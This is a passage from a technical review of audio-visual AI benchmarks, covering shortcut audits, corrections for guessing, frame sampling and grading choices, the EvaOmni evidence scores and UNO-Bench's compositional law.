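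Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, since the 77% has a margin of only 3 to 5 points.

#### Different models

Under the four-run rule, the result can't be higher than the weaker model's score. On WorldSense with audio only, Qwen3-Omni answered 46.0% of the questions correctly in both of its runs, while Audio Flamingo 3 did so for 20.7%. The share answered correctly in all four runs therefore could not exceed 20.7%, however many questions a stronger model could answer from the audio alone.

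Hu and colleagues also used different models for different inputs. They gave the text-only questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash, and used smaller open models for audio and video. On OmniVideoBench, the text-only figure was 16.0% and the audio-only figure was 8.2%, although the audio runs included the same text. This is probably because the models given audio were weaker. Results for different inputs are much easier to compare when the same model handles all of them.

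The four-run figures still give a cautious estimate of how many questions these models could answer reliably. On WorldSense, the two text-only models each answered about a quarter of the questions correctly twice. If their successes had been unrelated, both models would have done so on only 6% of the questions. The actual overlap was 14.4%, so some questions were easier than others for both models even without the video.

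#### Correcting for guesses

The counting rule also determines how many questions a model can appear to solve by luck. If *a* is the measured share and *c* is the share expected from guessing, an estimate of the share actually solved is

*s* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For one run on four-option questions, *c* is 25%. The 57.9% from silent video therefore becomes (57.9 − 25) / 75, or 44%. Lin and colleagues describe the uncorrected share as questions that remain answerable without audio, which is too high. These are their results for four benchmarks, with the correction added:

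| Benchmark | Silent video | Corrected | Video with sound | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense | 57.9% | 44% | 62.8% | 50% |
| Daily-Omni | 68.8% | 58% | 84.6% | 79% |
| OmniVideoBench | 44.9% | 27% | 53.8% | 38% |
| JointAVBench | 60.4% | 47% | 74.1% | 65% |

Even after the correction, sound adds only about 7 points on WorldSense. The comparison is inexact because it used Qwen3.5-Plus for the silent videos and a related model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for the videos with sound. On questions where Lin and colleagues tested both models without sound, Qwen3.5-Plus scored about 2 points higher, so using one model throughout would probably have shown a slightly larger benefit from sound.

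Kim and colleagues report that nearly 70 to 80% of the questions in OmniBench, WorldSense, Daily-Omni, UNO-Bench and AV-SpeakerBench (a test about people speaking in videos) were solvable without visual or auditory input. If they counted a question as solvable when Gemini 3 Flash got it right in either of two restricted runs, guessing alone would produce a rate of 44%. Correcting for guessing would lower the range to 47 to 64%, which is still far too high for benchmarks meant to test several modalities together.

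The four-run rule reduces the effect of luck. If every run is an independent guess, all four will be right only 0.4% of the time. But a model often repeats its guess. If both models always did so, all four runs would be right 6% of the time (25% × 25%), and the WorldSense results would fall from 14–16% to 8–10%.

When a model rules out some options and guesses among the rest, the correction counts some of its correct guesses as known answers, so the corrected figures still include the effect of partial shortcuts.

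#### What the audits agree on

After these adjustments, the WorldSense figures are compatible. A capable model can probably answer more than 40% of the questions from the picture alone, and others from the sound alone. A careful person given each modality in turn might well answer 77% of them. The share that weaker models answer correctly every time is much smaller. The percentage of questions that count as "solvable" therefore depends on who is answering and how often they must be right.

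The order of the benchmarks is less certain, because two studies disagree about WorldSense and Daily-Omni. Chen and colleagues found that only 23% of WorldSense questions needed both modalities, compared with 59% of Daily-Omni questions. Hu and colleagues found Daily-Omni worse. On that benchmark, models met the four-run rule for 28.4% of questions from text, 25.6% from audio and 29.4% from video, nearly twice the WorldSense figures. One Daily-Omni question asks which sound accompanied two police officers' target practice at an indoor shooting range, and the answer is gunfire. Such questions are easy even for weak models, which may be why Daily-Omni does so badly under a rule that depends on the weaker model.

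Chen and colleagues say that 98% of UNO-Bench's questions need both modalities, but the audit by Kim and colleagues puts the figure at 70 to 80%, the same range as for the other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' own ablation makes the 98% hard to believe, even allowing for partial shortcuts. If the claim were right, only 2% of the questions could be answered from one modality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.3% from audio alone, which means that it worked out about 20% of the answers after the correction for guessing. Its 33.7% from the picture alone adds another 12%, though some of these may be the same questions.

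Hu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the share of flawed questions. This is sensible, since a model can answer a good question without the evidence, by luck or because it knows an unusual fact. But if models that don't combine modalities keep answering the same questions correctly, the reason hardly matters to someone measuring joint reasoning.

### When the filter decides the result

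OmniReasoningBench has the best published evidence from a union test. Lin and colleagues ran it on the 750 questions about the videos themselves. The results are in per cent:

| Model | Format | Audio | Video | Either | Both | Gain over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Multiple choice | 22.7 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Open | 9.9 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 41.9 | 25.6 |
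| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple choice | 26.1 | 22.4 | 41.9 | 51.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open | 14.7 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 46.9 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multiple choice | 20.5 | 19.7 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Open | 12.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 46.9 | 26.7 |

Joint input beat the union in every case, by 9.9 to 26.7 points. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, as expected if lucky guesses raised the union's score. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus solved 212 questions only with both modalities but missed 77 that it had solved with one alone, for a net gain of 135 questions, or 18 points.

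As with OmniVideoBench, the screening had already removed questions that models could answer in a restricted run, so the low scores in restricted runs are partly a result of that selection.

Luck in the screening can't explain the gains, however. If a model gets certain questions right 30% of the time whatever it sees or hears, some of them will pass the filter by chance. When the model tries those questions again, it will still be right 30% of the time with both modalities, but it will be right in at least one of the two restricted runs 51% of the time. The union of the restricted runs would therefore score higher than the run with both modalities.

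A persistent weakness in the screening model could explain part of the gains. For example, if the answer is on a small sign that is visible for two seconds, the model might miss the sign in a silent video but find it when a speaker mentions it. The question would then pass the filter, and similar models would show the same pattern, although a person could answer from the picture alone. The three models in the test do little to rule this out, because they all come from the Qwen and Gemini families, which also supplied the models that described the videos and wrote the questions. Running the union test on models from other companies, such as Muse Spark and MiMo, would make the result more convincing, as would asking people to answer a sample of the questions with one modality missing.

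The union test also left out the benchmark's 400 questions that add a new figure or text. Kimi K3, which receives no sound, scored 50.8% on the multiple-choice questions of this type, compared with 21.4% on those about the videos themselves. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 46.0% on the same type without sound, and the related omni-modal model scored 60.4% with sound. The added material probably reveals some of the answers. The evidence for joint reasoning is therefore good for the first 750 questions and much weaker for the rest.

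EvaOmni has a similar problem. Hu and colleagues screened it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, then audited it with the same two models. Only 1.8% of the questions met the four-run rule from text alone, and 1.0% from audio alone. But they also tested two models that they had not used for screening. Qwen3.8-Flash was right in both text-only runs on only 3.8% of the questions, and MiMo-V2.5 scored slightly above 25% with text or audio alone. These results are more persuasive than the 1.8% because the screening had not removed the questions that these two models could solve.

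OMHBench uses its three-table construction instead of a filter, so removing one modality normally makes the answer impossible to calculate. Kim and colleagues found almost no questions that Gemini 3 Flash could solve with a modality missing, and they attribute the exceptions mainly to numbers the model picked out by chance. The contrast with the 70 to 80% for other benchmarks is somewhat exaggerated, because OMHBench has no answer options to guess from. Even so, designing questions to need a number from every modality is safer than selecting questions that a particular model failed to answer with one missing.

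### What a builder should publish

Average scores with and without sound are not enough for anyone else to repeat these checks. A builder should release the following with the questions:

- The model's answer to every question from the text alone, the sound alone, the picture alone and everything together. With these, anyone can calculate the union and see which questions the joint input gained or lost.
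- Results for at least two strong models from different companies, including one that played no part in writing or filtering the questions. The same model should handle every input, with the same number of frames and the same wording.
- Several runs with the options in different orders, the counting rule, and the score that guessing would produce under that rule. Refusals and unusable replies need their own count.
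- The filtering rule, the models that applied it, and the number of questions before and after. Without the rejected questions, readers can't tell how much of a low restricted score comes from selection.
- A check by people on a few hundred questions. One group should have only the sound and another only the picture, and the builder should report how often members of each group agree.
- Pairs of clips for the swap test, where the questions ask about one modality or the answer to each combination is known.

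Benchmarks should also label each question with the inputs that were enough for a model to solve it, and record which model was tested and when. Users can then calculate a separate score for the questions that needed both video and sound. The labels will need updating, because a newer model may be able to use silent video to answer a question that an older model could answer only with sound.

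## Running the models and scoring the answers

Two teams can run the same model on the same questions and report different scores because, for example, one sends more video frames or accepts "(B)" where the other accepts only "B". Readers need to know these settings before they compare results, because the settings can affect scores without changing what the model can do.

### How much of a recording reaches the model

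At one frame per second, a 30-minute video has 1,800 frames, which is more than many testers send. With evenly spaced frames, a cap of 512 gives the model one every 3.5 seconds, and a cap of 250 gives it one every 7.2 seconds. A two-second gesture has a 57% chance of appearing in a frame under the higher cap and 28% under the lower one. If the model receives the complete soundtrack, the audio may include a comment about a gesture that is missing from the frames.

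Once a video reaches the cap on frames, raising the sampling rate doesn't give the model any more of them. For OmniReasoningBench, Lin and colleagues sampled two frames per second but sent at most 512, so the cap affects any video longer than 256 seconds. For a 30-minute video, the model gets one frame every 3.5 seconds. They used the same settings for LVOmniBench, where the average video lasts 34 minutes and the model gets a frame about every four seconds.

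Which frames the testers leave out also matters. In the OmnixR tests, Chen and colleagues apparently kept only the first 250 frames for GPT-4o instead of spacing them evenly across the video. This method would show the model just over four minutes of a 30-minute video.

| | OmnixR (2024) | OmniReasoningBench | EvaOmni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Most frames sent | 250 for GPT-4o, all for Gemini | 512 | About 720, because no video exceeds 12 minutes |
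| Image size | 300 × 100 pixels for synthetic videos | Not stated | 480 pixels on the longer side |
| Sound | Gemini only | Full soundtrack, but none for vision-language models | Full soundtrack |

Shrinking a high-definition frame from 1,920 to 480 pixels wide leaves a sixteenth of its pixels and reduces letters 32 pixels high to 8. This does less harm in EvaOmni than it would elsewhere, because Hu and colleagues excluded videos with prominent text. However, testers don't always control image size, because providers of closed models set the resolution internally (*M³-Verse*, 2025).

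Some models also cut the audio short. In *MVEB* (2026), which tests models that turn videos into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, the audio limits range from 30 seconds to no limit. Other models, such as GPT-4o and Claude in the OmnixR tests, receive no sound. Claude's interface also accepted only five images, so Chen and colleagues left its video results blank. A blank was better than a zero, which would have looked like a failure to understand video.

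#### The same input or the best input

Models differ in how many video frames they need, so giving them all the same frames may not make a comparison fair. *LabInstruct* (2026) had two models grade AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures at different frame rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's average grade rose from 22.6 at two frames per second to 35.2 at eight, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's stayed between 34.5 and 36.3. The strong apparent disagreement between the two graders at the lower rate almost disappeared at the higher one.

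*MVEB* runs each model with its own settings, because a common setting would give half of the models input unlike their training data. However, *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) found that small vision-language models ranked differently when they all received the same frames. Some of the differences between published scores must therefore come from how the frames were sampled.

Someone buying a model wants to know how it performs at its best settings, while a researcher comparing how well models understand video should give every model the same input. Running a few hundred questions both ways would show whether the choice affects the ranking.

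Testers also have to decide how to score missing answers. In *CineMME* (2026), the provider's content filter blocked some of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's answers, and the model's multiple-choice score covers only valid responses. If a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 questions and the model gets 630 of the others right, it scores 70% on the questions it answered but 63% on the whole test. Both figures are worth reporting, since the blocked questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

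### When a transcript can replace the sound

Testers can include a vision-language model in a benchmark with sound by leaving the sound out or supplying a transcript. Lin and colleagues left the sound out for Kimi K3 and labelled the result "visual". The model's score of 26.5% on OmniReasoningBench is useful as a baseline, but it doesn't show how well the model would reason with a transcript.

In *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs*, Deria, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) gave five vision-language models automatic transcripts with timestamps and compared each with a related omni-modal model that received the audio itself. On audio-visual benchmarks, the vision-language models' average scores ranged from 2.2 points below to 3.0 points above those of their omni-modal counterparts.

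The models also differ in how well they understand video, so this doesn't show that a transcript is as good as sound. On the benchmark Video-Holmes, the smallest omni-modal model scored 34.6%. The related vision-language model scored 39.9% without sound or a transcript and 42.7% with a transcript, so most of its lead did not come from the transcript.

Transcripts fail when the sound itself matters. All five models given transcripts did worse than their omni-modal counterparts on MMAR-Bench, which includes music and sound effects. On a test of whether a sound matches the picture, MiniCPM scored 74.4% with the sound and 49.3% with a transcript, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question.

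A transcript can also give a model an unfair advantage. In *OmniEval* (2025), MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 41.1% on silent video, 54.9% with subtitles and only 27.8% with the original sound. A vision-language model given subtitles could therefore beat MiniCPM-o using the original sound. Written descriptions of other sounds, such as "glass breaks", help even more directly because the model no longer has to recognize the sound. In UNO-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that several open models did much better with descriptions of environmental sounds than with the recordings.

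A transcript is therefore a fair substitute for audio when the questions depend only on what people say, the transcript comes from software any user could run, and the results appear separately from those with real sound. Human transcripts, like those in OmniBench's text runs, are more accurate than the transcripts most users would have. Transcripts should keep their timestamps, since removing them lowered the score of Deria and colleagues' smallest model on Daily-Omni by 1.4 points. Testers should also give the omni-modal models the same transcript, to separate the effect of the transcript from that of the model.

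### Letters, free answers and numbers

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark, but the marking program has to recognize them. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on the video benchmark QBench-Video without showing it the videos. Its answers scored 17.3% with the official marking program and 50.8% with a more tolerant one. The official program rejected letters in parentheses, and 562 of the 868 answers were in that format. Lin and colleagues also mark unreadable replies as wrong, while OmnixR uses a model to extract the chosen option.

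To measure how much the options help, Piercy and colleagues asked the same questions with and without them. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated the free answers from 0 to 100 against the official answer, and a rating of 80 or more counted as correct. In a separate check, another model picked the option closest to each free answer, without seeing the video. These are Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores, in per cent:

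| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free answer, Claude as grader | Free answer, GPT as grader | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

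In the EgoSchema row, the same free answers scored 22.6%, 30.2% or 73.9% depending on how they were marked. Claude's average rating was 58 out of 100, so many answers must have been partly right but below the threshold. The drop from 80.6% to 22.6% is therefore poor evidence that the model had been relying on the options.

Piercy and colleagues also tested three AI agents that search a video in several steps. The agents did not see the answer options until they had finished searching and had to answer. In all 18 comparisons, their scores were within 3.4 points of their scores when the options were visible from the start. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer and had little effect on how well the agents found evidence. Withholding the options during the search is a good compromise for agents, although they can still rule out implausible options at the end.

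The question format can also change which model appears best. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.8% with answer options and Gemma 3 scored 78.0%. Without options, Gemma 3 scored slightly higher, at 32.0% compared with 30.3% for Qwen2.5-VL.

Numerical answers avoid much of this trouble because they are short and hard to guess. They suit counting and calculation but not questions about a speaker's motives. OmniReasoningBench uses a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to mark its numerical answers. If the questions specified the unit and rounding, a simple program could probably mark most of these answers, and the results would then not depend on a grading model.

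#### How reliable model graders are

Free-form answers usually need a person or a model to grade them. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a model grader agreed with each of three people on 96.7% to 97.5% of 764 answers. Most of those answers were wrong, so a grader that rejected every answer would also have agreed with people most of the time.

*LF-VideoQA* (2026) had three models judge whether answers asserted, contradicted or omitted particular claims. Agreement between each pair of models, measured by kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.78. That is good agreement, but the models could still be making the same mistakes.

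A grader that scores consistently may still be inaccurate. When Piercy and colleagues repeated the scoring, the standard deviation was never more than 0.65 points, but switching graders changed the measured accuracy by up to 11.9 points. Hu and colleagues also found that scores depended on the grader when they removed the answer options from EvaOmni. MiMo-V2.5 scored 45.0% with a DeepSeek grader and 37.7% with a Qwen grader. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 48.9% and 43.8% respectively, so it ranked higher with both graders. Free-answer scores from different graders should not appear in the same ranking, and people who have watched the video should check a sample of the grades.

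### EvaOmni: asking for the evidence as well

EvaOmni, which Hu and colleagues released in November 2026, keeps the multiple-choice format but also requires models to name the parts of the video that support their answers. Five PhD students wrote its 1,027 questions about 392 videos of 1 to 12 minutes, all uploaded after January 2025. To reduce contamination, the team showed Gemini 3.1 Pro three random frames from each video and excluded any video whose full content the model could reconstruct. The team acknowledges that this is only a rough check. A model may have trained on a video without being able to reconstruct it from three frames.

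A second annotator reviewed each question and approved about 78%. Disputed questions went to two more reviewers, who both had to approve them, raising the share to 82%. The approved questions then went through the model screening for shortcuts.

The benchmark has three levels. Level 1 has 436 questions that require matching sounds with what is on screen, for example by identifying a speaker. Level 2 has 438 questions about matters such as causes, emotions and intentions. Level 3 has 153 questions that require several steps of reasoning, at least five separate pieces of evidence, or evidence at least four minutes apart.

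#### The two evidence scores

Annotators marked the start and end of each piece of audio and visual evidence. A model has to return an option letter and its own lists of audio and visual intervals. The *coverage score* measures how many of the annotated pieces it found:

Coverage = *s*/2 × (audio pieces found / all audio pieces + visual pieces found / all visual pieces)

Here *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A piece counts as found if any of the model's intervals in the same modality overlaps it, however briefly.

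The *bottleneck score* measures timing. For each modality, it uses the intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that the model's and the annotators' intervals share, divided by the total time that either covers:

Bottleneck = *s* × the lower of (audio IoU, visual IoU)

Suppose a five-minute cooking video comes with the question of which pan the cook takes off the heat after the second timer rings. The annotators marked these intervals, and a model that chose the right pan returned its own:

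| | Annotators | Model | Pieces found | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0:40–0:50 and 2:00–2:10 | 2:05–2:15 | 1 of 2 | 5 s / 25 s = 0.20 |
| Visual | 2:10–2:20 | 2:10–2:25 | 1 of 1 | 10 s / 15 s = 0.67 |

The coverage score is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, or 75%. The bottleneck score is the lower IoU, 20%. With the wrong pan, both scores would be zero even if the intervals were perfect.

#### Results

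These are the overall scores for some of the 24 models, in per cent:

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.8 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.0 | 68.2 | 33.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Lite | 70.9 | 64.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 61.4 | 43.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 58.2 | 45.7 | 14.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 20.5 |
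| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 25.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Evidence scores do not always rise with accuracy. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answers slightly more questions correctly than MiMo-V2.5 but is clearly worse at timing the evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher on Level 3 than on Level 2 (79.1% against 73.6%), while its bottleneck score fell from 29.2% to 12.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that partial evidence may be enough to rule out the wrong options. The evidence in Level 3 is also more scattered, which makes a precise match harder even for a model that understood everything.

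Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 18 points lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, although it is newer and larger, and Hu and colleagues do not explain why. It scored 52.0% on Level 2 but 72.5% on Level 3, so a simple lack of ability seems unlikely to be the cause. Unusable replies or an interface problem could be responsible, and publishing the number of failed replies for each model would help identify the cause.

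The team also gave two models the annotated times and descriptions of the evidence. MiMo-V2.5's accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.6%, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's rose from 58.2% to 85.1%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding or recognizing the evidence. This test doesn't show how much each step contributes, because the descriptions also supply what the models should have seen and heard. Giving them only the times would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right moment.

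#### What the evidence scores miss

The coverage score is easy to exploit. A model that names the whole video overlaps every piece of evidence, so its coverage equals its accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash could have raised its coverage from 70.8% to 79.4% this way. The bottleneck score prevents this. In the cooking example, naming all five minutes would give an audio IoU of 20/300 and a visual IoU of 10/300, for a score of about 3%.

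But small timing errors lower the bottleneck score much more for short events. A model that sees one frame per second can't tell exactly when an action starts between two frames. If the model's interval is one second late, the IoU is 50% for three seconds of evidence and 94% for 30 seconds. Coarse frame sampling is probably not the main reason for the low scores, though, because the models are about equally imprecise with sound. Gemini 3.7 Flash's average IoU was 52.6% for audio and 51.1% for video.

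Frame caps could cause more problems in longer videos. *ReactionBench* (2026) acknowledges that its frames no longer matched seconds after sampling, and that one of its prompts did not account for this. If a model receives 512 frames from a 30-minute video and treats them as one per second, it will report an event that happens at 5:52 as happening at about 1:40. EvaOmni's videos are short enough to avoid a cap at this frame rate, but anyone extending the method to longer videos should put a timestamp next to each frame.

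The human bottleneck score also needs an explanation. The human experts had not written the questions, and they could pause and replay the videos. Dividing their bottleneck score (94.3) by their accuracy (96.8) gives an average IoU of about 97% on the questions they answered correctly. On a ten-second piece of evidence, starting one second late lowers the IoU to 90%. The experts must therefore have chosen almost the same intervals as the annotators, which would be surprising unless most of the intervals are long or have obvious boundaries. The models are surely worse than people at this task, but the 59-point gap may overstate the difference.

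Even a perfect interval doesn't prove that a model used the evidence. The model could choose an answer by elimination and then look for a scene that fits. Conversely, a model could use a remark correctly but report it ten seconds late and get a bottleneck score of zero. A more direct test would be to mute or black out the intervals that the model names and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on them.

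## Judging whether one kind of score predicts another

Someone who has a model's vision score could skip the omni-modal benchmarks if that score predicted how well the model combines sound and pictures. UNO-Bench allows a direct comparison of these abilities because it tests the same models on vision, on sound and on both together.

### UNO-Bench's compositional law

Chen and colleagues gave nine omni-modal models three sets of questions. The visual set draws on public vision-language benchmarks, including MMMU and MMMU-Pro, as well as the team's own questions. The audio set covers speech and other sounds, and the joint set has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions that combine sound with images or video. The team then fitted a formula, which it calls the compositional law:

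P_joint = *C* × (P_audio × P_visual)^α + *b*

Each P is an accuracy written as a fraction. The best fit was *C* = 1.0332, α = 2.1918 and *b* = 0.2422. The value of *b* is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The formula multiplies the two scores because the team assumes that a model unable to use one modality could only guess. Both scores have the same exponent because the team also assumes that models give both modalities equal weight when combining them.

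Qwen3-Omni scored 79.4% on audio and 63.3% on vision, so the prediction is

0.794 × 0.633 = 0.503

1.0332 × 0.503^2.1918 + 0.2422 = 0.471

Its actual joint score was 42.1%, 5 points lower. These are the results for all nine models, in per cent:

| Model | Audio | Visual | Joint, predicted | Joint, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 52.4 | 54.3 |
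| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70.7 | 62.8 | 41.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 79.4 | 63.3 | 47.1 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 60.2 | 50.7 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 54.1 | 44.7 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Ming-lite-Omni 1.5 | 58.3 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 28.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 54.4 | 42.7 | 28.4 | 27.8 |

The formula predicts that Qwen3-Omni would score 5.5 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Qwen3-Omni scored 2.8 points lower, so anyone using the formula to choose between them would have picked the wrong model.

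The curve accounts for 97.6% of the variation in the joint scores (R² = 0.976), but its shape depends mostly on four of the nine models, three of which are Gemini models. The other five scored between 27.8% and 32.6%, not far above chance. A curve that leaves out the audio score, 1.18 × P_visual^3.86 + 0.24, fits the same nine results even better, with an R² of about 0.99 and no more fitted constants. Audio ability surely matters on questions about sound, but models with high visual scores also tended to have high audio scores, and nine results aren't enough to separate the two effects.

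Chen and colleagues tried four other formulas, and in every one the audio score had a negative coefficient. The best of them had an R² of 0.999 but implied that a higher audio score lowers the joint score. The team rejected the more complex formulas as overfitted, meaning that they fit chance patterns in a small dataset. This is reasonable, but the small dataset also weakens the case for the formula the team kept.

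The law can't hold for much stronger models either. It predicts a joint score of 100% for a model that scores about 93% on both other sets, and 127.5% for one that scores 100% on both.

Because α is greater than 1, the predicted joint score rises faster and faster as the other scores improve. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an emergent ability in strong models. A simpler explanation is that many questions require several correct observations. If a question requires two from the sound and two from the picture, and a model's successes are independent, its chance of getting all four right is (P_audio × P_visual)². Apart from guessing, this is close to the fitted curve.

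The team limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning and turned reasoning off for the two Flash models, so the constants might differ under normal settings. It also acknowledges that the law may not hold on benchmarks with a different mix of abilities. Publishing predictions for new models before running them on the joint questions would be a much stronger test.

The data support a general tendency for models that are much better at vision and hearing to be much better at combining them too. This doesn't seem to depend on the multiple-choice format, since the top five models come in the same order on UNO-Bench's 250 open-ended problems, each of which is divided into steps worth 10 points in total.

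### The same models on several video benchmarks

Lin and colleagues provide more recent evidence. They tested models on Video-MMMU, which measures what a model learns from instructional videos, and on benchmarks designed for joint reasoning. Their results are in per cent:

| Model | Video-MMMU | OmniVideoBench | LVOmniBench | OmniReasoningBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.1 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 53.8 |
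| Muse Spark 1.1 | 85.2 | 55.8 | 52.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 84.6 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 52.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 79.1 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 73.1 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 68.3 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 53.9 | 29.3 | 32.0 | – |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With *n* models, and *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks,

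ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared rank differences between Video-MMMU and OmniVideoBench add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/504, or 0.93. But the two rankings differ only among the top four models, and ρ for those four is 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus score 84.3% and 84.6% on Video-MMMU, but Gemini leads by 6.9 points on OmniVideoBench. The margin of error for that difference is about 4 points, so the lead is probably real.

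Video-MMMU separates strong models from weak ones but doesn't help much in choosing among the strong ones, whose scores are within 2 points of each other. MMMU-Pro is saturated and has the same problem. Gemini 4 Argon scores within a point of the leaders on MMMU-Pro but 18 points below Gemini 3.7 Flash on EvaOmni, although unusable replies may explain part of that gap.

The 0.93 may also exaggerate how well vision scores predict joint reasoning scores. Lin and colleagues' settings suggest that the omni-modal models received the soundtrack on Video-MMMU too, so both scores partly measure how well a model understands speech. A vision score can't predict the joint reasoning score of a model that receives no sound. Kimi K3, which received none, scored 26.5% on OmniReasoningBench, lower than even the small omni-modal model Qwen3-Omni.

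One joint-reasoning benchmark doesn't necessarily predict another either. The rank correlation between OmniVideoBench and LVOmniBench is 0.90, no higher than the correlation between OmniVideoBench and Video-MMMU. With eight models, a difference of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful, so we can't tell from these figures which benchmark is the better predictor.

Training can also move two scores in opposite directions. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on their own examples, then continued training the resulting model with each of two existing reinforcement-learning methods. This further training raised the score on OmniReasoningBench by 2.2 points with one method and 3.1 with the other, but lowered the score on OmniVideoBench by 2.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. These changes are small enough to be noise, although both methods also lowered the scores on LVOmniBench and Video-MMMU. Lin and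 colleagues' own method raised all four scores.

Comparisons like these should use results from a single team. Lin and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 55.5% on OmniVideoBench, but the benchmark's makers report 61.8%. That 6.3-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

#### Correlations within one benchmark

*AVI-Bench* reports correlations between its parts across 28 models. The reasoning score has a correlation of 0.94 with the overall average, partly because the average includes the reasoning score. A separate part that tests simple properties such as volume, colour and shape provides a better comparison. Its correlations with the perception, understanding and reasoning scores range from 0.73 to 0.86.

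Those are strong correlations, but individual models can be far from the trend. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same overall average, 40.7% and 40.4%, yet GPT-4o scored 0.4% on the simple sound questions and Gemini scored 17.9%. GPT-4o received its audio version's written description of each recording instead of the sound itself, and such a description can easily omit how loud a sound is.

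### Conflicting signals and knowing when to abstain

The joint-reasoning benchmarks above use fixed clips in which sound and picture normally agree. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tests models when the two disagree. It uses 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar, that people can recognize about equally well from a video, an audio recording or a written description. Each question requires the model to identify the subject and then recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has.

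The researchers then replaced the video, the sound, the text or any combination of these with material about other subjects. This gives eight versions of each of 255 questions. They made one set with real clips and another with AI-generated ones, for a total of 4,080 versions. The swap test described earlier uses similar replacements, but here one of the five answer options is to abstain. People judged which answer was right for each version.

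These are some of the accuracies on the AI-generated clips, in per cent:

| Model | Nothing replaced | One source replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 70.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 91.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 | 65.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 89.8 | 78.2 | 51.9 | 81.8 |

Qwen3-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 score the same when all the sources agree, and almost the same when one is replaced. When all three are replaced and the right response is nearly always to abstain, their scores differ by 49 points, a gap that an ordinary benchmark would not show.

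The results with two sources replaced are harder to interpret. People abstained in fewer than 2% of these cases, which is surprising because the three sources may now show three different things. The answer options probably explain this, since a person can work out which source to trust if only the original source fits one of the options. Gemini 2.0 abstained in 44% of these cases and usually lost marks for it, but abstaining might be sensible outside a multiple-choice test.

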